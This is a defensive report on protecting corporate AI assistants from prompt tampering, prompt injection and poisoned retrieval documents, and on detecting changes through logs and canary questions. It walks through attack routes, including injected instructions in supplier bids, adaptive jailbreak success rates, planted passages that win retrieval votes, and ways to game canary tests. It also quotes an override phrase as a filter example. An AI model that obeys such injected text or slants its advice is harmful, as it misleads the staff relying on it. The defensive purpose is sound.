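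A firm has to decide which assistants are worth the effort of protecting. It could sort them into tiers, tell users who is responsible for each one, or limit how widely authors can share them.

| Option | How it works | What it helps with | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | The more people or the more important the decisions an assistant affects, the stricter the review | Puts reviewers' time where a change would do most harm | A tool with three users may still decide a large contract |
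| Ownership labels | Users see the author, the date of the last change and whether anyone has reviewed it | Stops staff from mistaking a colleague's experiment for a vetted tool | Many people ignore labels, and the author may be the attacker |
| Limits on sharing | Only the author's own team can use an assistant until someone reviews it | Contains both deliberate bias and borrowed prompts | Staff can copy the text into assistants of their own |

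Labels are the cheapest option and probably the weakest, since general warnings did little to change people's behaviour in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Tiers and sharing limits work well together. If 2% of the 384,000 assistants were important or widely shared enough to need approval, reviewers would have about 31 changes to check a day, which would take less than three hours. An assistant's tier should depend on the decisions it is used for as well as its number of users. Otherwise, an assistant that a small purchasing team uses to rank bids would be in the same tier as one that writes birthday messages.

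An author can add bias to an assistant's instructions after colleagues have come to trust it, so a firm needs to review later changes as well as the version first shared. The platform can keep giving colleagues the reviewed version until someone approves the new one. For assistants that don't require review, the platform could at least tell users that the instructions have changed and show them the difference.

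Signatures are useful even where nobody reviews the text. The platform can sign each version automatically when its author saves it through the normal editing page. A change that an intruder writes directly to the database would have no valid signature, so the loader would reject it in any of the 384,000 assistants. The author could still save instructions that mislead colleagues, but that version would carry their own name.

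### What official guidance asks for

The most specific wording about prompts comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that offers free security guidance. The standard contains 191 testable requirements in three levels, and Level 1 applies to every AI application, including internal tools. In one online copy of the chapter *Model Lifecycle Management*, Level 1 includes requirement 3.4.2, under which prompt templates must be "stored in version control with change history and require approved review before deployment". It also includes requirement 3.4.1, under which prompt stores must not be "shared across environment boundaries", for example between testing and live operation. Requirement numbers may change between versions, so a firm that cites them should name the version, which is now 1.0.

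It is less clear whether system prompts must be signed. A Japanese translation of the chapter, *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, includes a Level 1 requirement (3.1.2) that authorised parties sign all model files and configurations, with a check at deployment and at loading. The requirement lists items such as weights and safety models but not prompts, so a firm could argue that it doesn't cover the system prompt.

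OWASP's better-known Top 10 for LLM Applications says less about tampering. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* dates the latest edition to 4 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists its ten categories, none of which is named after changes to stored instructions. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 category "system prompt leakage" is now "hidden context exposure" and covers hidden text that an attacker can "read back", but keeping prompts secret would not by itself stop an intruder from overwriting them.

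OWASP's *Development-time threats* calls system prompts "behaviour-shaping assets", and OWASP's *General controls* includes them among the assets that a security programme must cover.

The US standards agency NIST is still developing control overlays, which will adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The project page has a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The overlay for assistants based on language models is still only a proposal, with no provision on prompts for firms to follow. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft. Firms can already use the general controls in SP 800-53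 for approving configuration changes (CM-3) and verifying the integrity of software and information (SI-7).

The British government's January 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI asks developers to keep an audit log of changes to system prompts. A log helps a firm reconstruct a change but does not prevent one. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, is useful for planning tests but sets no requirements. OWASP (2026) has linked more of its new Top 10 to the catalogue.

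None of these documents binds a private consultancy by itself. The British code is voluntary, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. But a client or regulator can make any of them compulsory, and OWASP encourages buyers to cite its requirements when they assess suppliers. A consultancy's contracts with clients may therefore be the most likely source of a binding duty to protect prompts.

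### Controls against routes

The table shows how far each control protects against the main ways of changing an assistant's instructions or answers.

| Control | Outsider with a database flaw | Administrator acting alone | Author of a shared assistant | Supplier's update | Router or planted document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission checks on every endpoint | Helps, unless the intruder has a valid login | No | Protects only other people's assistants | No | No |
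| Parameterised values and a fixed list of field names | Stops SQL injection | No | No | No | No |
| Separate prompt store | Keeps flaws elsewhere away from the prompts | No | No | No | No |
| Read-only account for the running assistant | Stops changes made through the assistant | No | No | No | No |
| Approval by a second person | No, if the intruder writes straight to the store | Yes, if the system enforces it and the reviewer sees the purpose | Only in tiers that require review | Only if the firm reviews updates | No |
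| Signature check at every load | Yes, unless the intruder has the key | Yes, unless they can sign or alter the loader | Only if signing requires approval | No, if the supplier signs its own text | No |

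## How can a firm keep documents from steering the assistant?

A supplier's brochure can steer the assistant even if the firm uses signed prompts and tight database permissions, because the firm wants the assistant to read it. The firm can try to make the model ignore any instructions in the brochure, or restrict what the assistant can do after reading it. If the brochure instead makes a false claim, the firm needs controls on the documents themselves.

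### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection does not

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping outside text separate from the command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. He writes that a model only predicts the next token, so labelling a document as data gives the model a hint but does not enforce that separation.

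David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he thinks they may never fully repair a language model. He advises firms to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

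Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets software tell a command from a value. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and they conclude that developers have to enforce the separation outside the model.

Test results are the best reply to this pessimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, citing the model's system card (the developer's safety report). If a model resists practically every attack, a firm may not care that nobody can prove it safe. But a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried, whereas a parameterised query works for every possible input. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the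 true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and it could be higher still because real attackers choose their situations.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and both over anything in a document. They give the model conflicting texts and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. The model may instead learn only what attacks usually look like, as the title of *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) suggests. It can then still obey an attack that looks different.

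In a November 2026 experiment, researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, and then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller set, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The researchers think the larger set consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

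Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks. OpenAI also trains an automated attacker to harden its models, and says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models already get near-perfect scores on the commonly used tests. Such a score is therefore weak evidence that a new model can resist attacks.

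The models that firms can now rent or install still perform differently on harder tests. Many of the figures come from Gray Swan, the security company whose researchers ran the hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Its benchmark measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the benchmark results included in the Opus 5 system card in July 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report newer results, which Gray Swan published in its own public tracker in December.

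| Model | Where the result appeared | At least one success in 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's system card, July | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's system card, July | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Anthropic's system card, July | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's system card, July | 20.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, December | 2.3% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker, December | 2.5% |
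| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker, December | 64.7% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker, December | 94.3% |

Anthropic's current models are close behind Google's in the December results. The July and December figures may not be comparable, because Gray Swan now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark. Still, the differences between models are large enough to affect which one a firm chooses. A firm that runs Nemotron on its own servers to keep client data private would be far more exposed to prompt injection than one that rents Gemini 4.

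Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also tests models privately for AI developers, so it has commercial ties to some of the companies it ranks. It collects attacks in public competitions, where people adapt their text to the models they are attacking. That makes the benchmark harder than a list of attacks written in advance, but participants may not have tuned their attacks to the newest model.

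Attackers who adapt to the model under test can succeed much more often. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reported that when Gray Swan's Shade tool adapted its attacks in a coding environment, the success rate was 7.03%, or 2.09% with extra safeguards around the model. The two tests used different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. Against the older Opus 4.5, Shade succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

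Developers' own tests are harder to compare. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and found that 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. The lower score for indirect injection is a concern for a consultancy because its assistant mostly reads other people's documents.

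### Filters for incoming text

A filter examines text before the model uses it. The crudest filters search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Other filters use a second model to check the text. In the version tested in *INFUSE* (2026), the second model answers yes or no to whether each piece of outside text tries to override instructions. If it answers yes, the software replaces the text with a notice that the input was blocked.

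*INFUSE* also tests a gentler method, in which a model rewrites the outside text as "neutral, factual information only". This should remove commands but leave numbers, code and file names unchanged. A third method, spotlighting, keeps the original wording and marks the outside text so the model can tell it from the developer's instructions. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), spotlighting's inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%, but noted that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

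These methods have often failed against attackers who know how they work. In 2025, researchers tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The second model is also a language model, so an attacker can try to inject instructions into it too.

Filters can also remove material that staff need. The filter PromptGuard discards every document it flags in full. Help Net Security reported that under one attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the assistant completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks. Professional documents contain many genuine instructions to people. A tender may say that bidders "must disregard the previous schedule", and an overcautious filter could remove the page with the new deadline.

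A filter that looks for commands will usually miss a false claim. Suppose Cedar's brochure says the company has never defaulted on a loan, when it defaulted last year. A yes-or-no filter finds no instruction in that sentence. The rewriting filter may even help Cedar, because removing the sales language makes the claim look like a neutral fact. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes such manipulation as largely invisible to current defences. It adds that false claims don't always work. In a 2026 study that it cites, eight models reviewed code with comments that claimed an earlier audit, and the comments made no significant difference to what the models concluded.

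### Designs that limit what a document can do

Other researchers assume that a document will sometimes steer the model, so they put ordinary software around the model to limit the consequences. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose the consultant asks the assistant to compare two bids and email the result to her manager.

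1. A planning model sees her request but not the bids. It writes a short program that fetches the bids, extracts the relevant facts, compares them and emails the manager.
2. A second model reads the bids and extracts the facts. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it, and checks the labels before each action.

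If Cedar's bid contains an instruction to send Alder's prices to an outside address, the prices won't be sent, because the program has no step for sending them and the model that read the instruction can't send email. This protection works even if nobody recognises the instruction.

While under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for AI agents, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. The same system without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, and a firm would have to rebuild its assistant to use it, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

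Progent is easier to add to an existing assistant. It checks every use of a tool against written rules, such as one that allows email only to colleagues. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they then wrote to get past Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but they tried a single attack template on a weak model and consider it an open question whether Progent can withstand such attacks. Most published results for such designs come from fixed attacks, and filters also looked strong against fixed attacks until attackers adapted.

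David C recommends a simpler rule, that the assistant should have no more privileges than whoever wrote the text it is reading. If Copilot had followed this rule in EchoLeak, an outsider's email could not have been in the same context as the firm's internal files. But the rule would make the assistant much less useful to a consultancy, because much of its job is to compare outside claims with internal research.

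*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the assistant read everything but checks its proposed actions. Before an action, the software repeats the last step with a cleaned version of the outside text. If the assistant no longer proposes the same action, the original text probably caused it, so the software removes the instruction from the text and lets the task continue. In tests on AgentDojo with three commercial models, no attack succeeded and the assistant completed 76.1% of the tasks.

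All these designs depend on knowing where a text came from. Most treat whatever the user types as trustworthy, so if a consultant pastes a supplier's email into her question, the email is trusted as much as her own words. One design, FIDES, also treats a text as trusted if a developer forgot to label it. A firm should treat unlabelled text as untrusted and give staff a separate box for pasted material.

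### A permitted action can still deliver a false summary

Blocking unauthorised actions does not prevent misleading answers. If text in Cedar's bid causes the model to leave out last year's default, every step still follows the plan and the answer still goes to the person who asked for it.

CaMeL's designers say that it does not aim to protect against attacks that change only the text of an answer, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. Later designs have not added this protection. The other systems that Narisetty and colleagues compare also control actions, and AgentSentry's researchers count an attack as successful only if the assistant carries out an unauthorised action, so an assistant could give slanted advice in every conversation and still get a perfect score.

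Even tests built around professional work do not measure whether an attacker can change the assistant's advice. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* includes a task in which an assistant analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says its attacks worked on leading models from every provider. But *FrontierBreach* measures outcomes such as stolen data and ransomware, not changes in which bonds the assistant recommends.

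The gap is hard to close because documents are supposed to influence the assistant's advice. If an assistant tries to send an email only because of an instruction in a brochure, the brochure has too much influence. But if the assistant changes its recommendation after reading a supplier's accounts, that may be what the consultant wanted. AgentSentry's method of repeating a step would reveal the influence in both cases, but software can't determine from the influence alone whether it was legitimate.

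A firm can still limit a document's influence by having a model read each supplier's documents separately and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as total debt, defaults and certificates. Ordinary code would then calculate the risk scores. Cedar's bid could no longer make Alder look risky, because Alder's form would not draw on it. The forms would also have no field for an instruction to rank Cedar first. To lower its own score from 38 to below Alder's 31, Cedar would have to get a specific false fact into its form, and a consultant could check that fact. This design suits a fixed scoring method but would be less useful for an open question, such as whether the client should enter a new market.

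### Who may add to the library

The earliest defence against a false fact is to control how documents enter the knowledge base. Many firms let any member of a project save files there, and the search software may then offer those files to everyone. It is safer to keep the firm's reviewed research, project files and outside material in separate collections. A new bid, for example, goes into the outside collection and stays visible only to the project that received it. Someone who knows the subject has to approve it before other teams' assistants can use it as a source.

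The approver should ask who wrote the document and what they gain if readers believe it. Judging a document by its style is unlikely to catch reports as polished as those of Chen and colleagues, and a hurried reviewer may miss one wrong debt figure. A firm with thousands of new files a day could reserve careful approval for collections used for important decisions and let the rest expire when a project ends.

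Software can remove hidden text at this stage. Most of the web instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to ordinary visitors. If the software converts a page into an image and reads the words from that image, it keeps out of the library any text that the browser doesn't display, as well as white text on a white background. Very small type may survive, and so will anything a human reader could see.

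Email needs a different approach because a firm can't approve each message before it arrives. When the assistant compares suppliers, the firm could exclude messages from outside the firm unless the consultant selects them herself. She would then know that the material includes a bidder's words.

### Labels and dates

Source labels let a reader judge a claim by its origin. If the assistant writes "Cedar has no record of default" and adds "according to Cedar's bid, filed on 3 March", the reader can see that the claim comes from Cedar itself. The label should come from the firm's records of who supplied the file and how it arrived, because an attacker who writes a document can put any author's name on it.

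A label in the context may also help the model, but the model can ignore it, just as it can ignore the marks used in spotlighting. Software can apply the label more strictly, for example by stopping the assistant from stating a supplier's financial condition unless at least one passage comes from a source the supplier doesn't control, such as an auditor. Without such a passage, the assistant would say that it has only the supplier's own account.

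Document dates help the assistant handle facts that change. A credit report from 2023 may have been accurate then but misleading now, even if nobody has tampered with it. But if the search software always ranks the newest document first, an attacker can put a false document at the top by giving it today's date. The firm should therefore record when each file arrived, as well as the date printed on it, and have a person review any new document that contradicts several older ones.

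### When passages vote

A firm can also require several sources to agree. Suppose the consultant asks whether Cedar has defaulted on a loan in the past three years, and the true answer is yes. The search returns eight genuine passages and two planted ones that say no.

If the model reads all ten passages together, an instruction in a planted passage can affect how it treats the eight genuine ones. The software can prevent this by giving the model one passage at a time. For each passage, the model answers "yes", "no" or "not stated", and ordinary code counts the answers. A planted passage can then affect only its own vote. If all eight genuine passages mention the default, the correct answer gets eight votes out of ten.

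Occasional misreadings do little harm. If the model reads each genuine passage correctly 90% of the time and otherwise gives the false answer, the vote still gives the correct answer about 96% of the time, assuming the misreadings are independent. The vote is much more sensitive to what the genuine passages contain than to these misreadings.

| Situation | Votes for the truth | Votes for the false answer | Result |
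|---|---|---|---|
| All eight genuine passages mention the default | 8 | 2 | The truth wins |
| Three mention it | 3 | 2 | The truth wins |
| Two mention it | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| One mentions it | 1 | 2 | The false answer wins |
| All eight discuss defaults, but four repeat an old mistake | 4 | 6 | The false answer wins |
| The attacker plants six of the ten passages | 4 | 6 | The false answer wins |

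Most passages about Cedar will concern its products, prices or staff, so silence is the most likely reason for the vote to fail. Let *k* be the number of planted passages among the ten, and *s* the share of genuine passages that give the true answer. The truth wins if

*s*(10 − *k*) > *k*.

The attacker needs five planted passages to tie the vote if every genuine passage answers the question, but only two if a quarter of them do. Each planted passage adds a false vote and pushes a genuine passage out of the top ten.

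Copied mistakes can also distort the vote. The four passages that repeat an old mistake might be slides that consultants made from one wrong answer. Counting sources instead of passages would reduce those four votes to one, and the false answer would lose by four votes to three, even if the planted passages came from two different sources. This requires the software to identify the slides' shared origin, which it can't do from their wording alone if each author rewrote the claim.

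A firm can also set a minimum, such as three votes for the winning answer and a lead of at least two. If the vote falls short, the assistant reports that the sources conflict or contain too little information. In the table, this rule would block the false answer that won two to one, but it would also block the correct answer that won three to two and still accept the false answers that won six to four.

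The minority of passages is sometimes right. If Cedar defaulted last week, two new reports may say so while eight older ones say it has never defaulted. A vote would then discard the only two passages the consultant needed. The software can reduce this risk by counting only passages written after the latest date the event could have happened, but it must be able to identify which facts can change.

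Voting works for questions that a single passage can answer. No single passage can answer "Which supplier is safer?" if the passages about Cedar don't contain Alder's accounts. The software has to divide the question into smaller ones about debts, defaults and deliveries, and someone has to decide which of these matter. An attacker who can't win the vote on defaults may still benefit if nobody asks about defaults.

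### Removing planted passages

Software can look for planted passages before the model answers. It can flag several almost identical passages from recently added files, or a passage that opens with the exact wording of a likely question, as those in PoisonedRAG did. These signs are typical of cruder attacks than MIRAGE, which needed only one document, written to look genuine.

Another test is to leave out one source at a time and see whether the answer changes. If Cedar looks safest only when its own brochure is included, the consultant should know that her recommendation depends on it. The software should leave out all the files from one source together, because if it removes only one of two planted passages, the other can keep the answer the same. The test can't show that the decisive source is false, since removing the one honest auditor's report in a library would also change the answer.

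Deleting a document that someone has confirmed is false may not be enough, because the search index stores its passages separately and the system may also have saved answers based on them. If the software labels every passage and saved answer with the original file's identifier, it can remove them all in one step. Slides that consultants wrote from a false answer carry no such identifier, so someone has to find them by searching for the false claim.

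## How would a firm find out, and what must it then do?

Signature checks miss false reports in the knowledge base and biased rules that a reviewer approved, and a change that affects few people can go unreported for years. The firm therefore also has to search its logs and the assistant's answers for evidence of tampering.

### Does a changed prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", with no file changes and no unusual processes. The last two claims are plausible. Many security tools watch a server for altered program files and unfamiliar programs, and an intruder who overwrites one row in a database produces neither. But the command that overwrites the row still passes through systems that can record it. Whether they do depends on how the firm has set them up, as Kiledjian objected in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*.

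In the attack CodeWall described, the intruder sends one database command inside one web request. The web server can log when the request arrived and from which network address. The database can keep an audit log, which lists each command with its time and the account that ran it. After an SQL injection, the audit log shows the assistant's account, so it does not identify the intruder. A command that rewrites the assistant's instructions is still suspicious, because the assistant's normal work does not require one. Investigators can match the times in the two logs to find the request.

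If an intruder changes the assistant's prompt without going through the release process, the firm's version history will have no entry for the change. The firm can still find it by comparing the live prompt with the last approved version in that history.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Who could erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server log | When a request arrived and from where | Often the request's contents | Server administrators |
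| Database audit log | The command, the time and the account | The person behind a shared account | Database administrators, and an intruder if the log is in the same database |
| Version history | The approved text and who approved it | When and how someone bypassed the release process | Administrators of the version control system |
| Nightly backups | The prompt as it stood each night | A change that someone reversed before the next backup | Backup administrators |
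| Context record | The text behind each answer | Changes made after the text left the firm's software | Administrators of the record |

Someone who tampers with the assistant may also be able to delete the log entries that record it. The firm can send a copy of every entry to a separate system, run by people who do not administer the assistant. An intruder or a dishonest administrator would then need access to both systems to hide a change.

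The firm only needs to log changes to the prompts, which avoids the expense of logging every command in a busy database. CodeWall counted 384,000 assistants. Even if staff edited each one once a year, the log would grow by about 1,050 entries a day. These entries contain little personal information beyond the editor's name.

### Keeping a record of the context

An audit log can show when someone changed the prompt, but not which answers the change affected. The firm also needs a record of the exact context it sent to the model for each answer. With this record, an investigator could see that a consultant's comparison of Cedar and Alder drew on a false supplier report, even if someone has since deleted the report.

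Storing the context for every question costs little. If the average context is 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes, 500,000 questions a month would produce 20 gigabytes. Proving which model produced an answer takes more space. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system in which the AI supplier also stores numbers from the model's calculation, so that an auditor can check whether the supplier ran the model it advertises. This takes about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, so 500,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 250 gigabytes a month.

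The larger drawback is the risk to privacy. The record would hold client plans, private emails and everything staff ask the assistant, so it would attract thieves as much as the assistant's own database. Deleting it quickly reduces that risk but limits an investigation. If the firm keeps contexts for 90 days and discovers a change eight months after it was made, it can't reconstruct the answers from roughly the first five months.

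As a compromise, the firm could delete the full text after a short time and keep a small index for longer. For each answer, the index would list the user, the time, the hash of the system prompt and the identifiers of the retrieved documents. The firm could then still find everyone who received an answer based on a particular prompt or report. *A2AS* (2025) suggests another way to store less: log the full request only when a prompt fails its integrity check. This preserves evidence of the failure but not of answers the assistant gave before the checks began.

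Hash chaining makes later edits to the record visible. Each entry *rᵢ* gets a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash:

*hᵢ* = H(*rᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*).

If someone alters or removes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. An administrator could hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so the firm should regularly store the latest hash somewhere administrators can't change it. *AEX* (2026) combines hash chains with digital signatures to link each model output to its request. If AI suppliers adopted such a scheme, a firm could check whether a router had altered a request or an answer on the way. The firm's own context record can't show this, because its software writes the record before the text reaches the router.

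### When the log itself is incomplete

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the audit log. He then found that a user could cause this deliberately with an ordinary request. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a researcher at another company had reported the problem a year earlier.

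Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. The company did not inform customers. It told Korman that it would not assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because the fix would reach customers automatically. Korman objects that customers still need to know, because their logs from before the fix may be incomplete. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) likewise argued that the gap undermined the credibility of the audit system.

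Korman was mainly concerned about employees who secretly read confidential files. Missing log entries would also hamper a firm that found a false supplier report in its library. The firm would use the log to identify the staff whose answers drew on the report, so anyone whose entry was missing would not get a warning.

In a case more directly related to tampering, Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, did not log some changes to assistants' settings, although Microsoft's documentation said it would. A firm can check for such gaps by changing a test assistant's settings, having it open a test file, and confirming that both events appear in the log. It should repeat the test after updates.

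### What canary questions can detect

Logs help only if somebody knows what to look for. The firm can test the assistant's answers directly by asking canary questions, which have known answers, and comparing the share it gets right with an earlier result. This can also reveal a poisoned document or a fault at the AI supplier.

The number of questions it needs depends on how large a fall it wants to detect. If the share falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the firm needs about

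*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions before the change and the same number after it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. To detect a fall from 95% to 90%, the firm needs about 430 questions each time.

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one every three years, but each test would then need about 940 questions.

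A five-point fall would come from a crude change. The next table shows how often a set of 430 varied questions would include at least one affected by a narrower change, assuming the firm picks the questions' subjects at random.

| Share of subjects affected | Average number of affected questions | Chance that at least one is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.5 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 2.2 | 88% |
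| 0.05% | 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.004% | 0.02 | 2% |

A test can include questions on an affected subject and still miss the change. If tampering affects 0.5% of subjects, about two of the 430 answers go wrong and the total score falls by about half a percentage point. The firm would need to ask about 31,000 questions both before and after the change to detect a fall in the total score from 95% to 94.5%.

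The firm can do much better by tracking each question separately and concentrating on important decisions. Suppose it has 50 questions about such decisions, asks each one five times a day, and investigates when at least four of the five answers to a question are wrong. If an untouched assistant gets each answer wrong 5% of the time, independently, the firm would have a false alarm about once every two years. If tampering made the assistant answer one of these questions wrongly 80% of the time, the firm would have a 74% chance of noticing on the first day and a 93% chance within two days. These 250 questions a day would be far more useful against a narrow change than 430 questions about everything, provided that one of the 50 covers the affected subject.

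A change that applies only when a particular client's name appears is much harder to find. Canary questions are very unlikely to reveal it unless they include that name. A firm with 2,000 clients could try 50 names a day in a standard question and cover them all in 40 days. But if the change also requires a particular subject, such as one client's choice of supplier, there may be hundreds of thousands of combinations to test.

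When the assistant compares suppliers, the firm can also test whether their names affect the result. It gives the assistant the accounts of Cedar and another supplier, then asks again with the names exchanged. The assistant should prefer the same accounts both times, so the supplier it names should change. If it recommends Cedar both times, the name or something the assistant has retrieved about Cedar is influencing it. Nobody needs to know the right answer to run this test, but it would miss the rule about certificates if each certificate stayed with its accounts.

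The questions must also stay secret. An administrator who knows them could tell the assistant to answer them correctly and distort its other answers, or to exempt the account that sends them from the distortion. The firm should send the questions from ordinary-looking accounts and regularly replace some of the questions. An experiment on disguising one model as another supports replacing them. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one on 48 types of test question. The imitation passed on those types but failed on 12 new ones.

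### Telling from the answers that something has changed

Canary questions require known answers, but other methods only check whether the assistant still answers as it used to. Levin and colleagues' *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025) presents a test of whether two groups of answers are likely to come from the same system prompt. The researchers found that even minor changes to a prompt could produce measurably different answers.

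In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 short book reviews under each of three system prompts. Two of the prompts had an extra sentence that described the model as very gloomy or very cheerful and told it to ignore that description. Individual reviews looked normal. But when the researchers scored the tone of all the reviews, those from both altered prompts differed from those written under the original, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a trillion trillion times. Even the cheerful sentence made the reviews less positive on average, so a statistical test can detect a change without showing what the person who made it wanted.

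The same paper shows that this approach is weak against narrow changes. Dima and colleagues mixed texts from two older OpenAI models and tried to detect small differences in the proportions. Using text length, they detected a difference of two percentage points 84% of the time with 22,000 texts, but never detected a difference of one point. Tampering that affects 0.5% of answers would be even harder to detect, unless the firm concentrated its questions on the affected subject.

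The method in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer answers, but it is designed to help the owner of a stolen prompt recognise it in someone else's product. It sends each of 25 questions three times, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and uses these to measure how close the answers are to the original assistant's. On the same model, its average AUC was 0.876, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In a separate test, it still scored at least 0.889 after another model had completely rewritten the prompts.

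The method's tolerance of rewording helps catch thieves but probably makes tampering harder to catch, because a prompt with one added rule would still resemble the original. The method could also mistake an innocent change of style for an entirely different prompt. On one task with short answers, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the score from 0.978 to 0.547. Questions with one standard answer reveal little about the prompt, so a firm would learn more from test questions whose answers vary with the prompt.

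### Cheap tests for changes at the supplier

A firm also needs to know whether its AI supplier has changed the model. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

The cheapest test uses the probabilities a model calculates for its next token, which some suppliers provide. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" and compared the average probabilities of the first token in the reply. The method scored an AUC of 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices. A test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year. The researchers monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found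 37 suspected changes. Two suppliers they asked declined to share details, and two others didn't reply.

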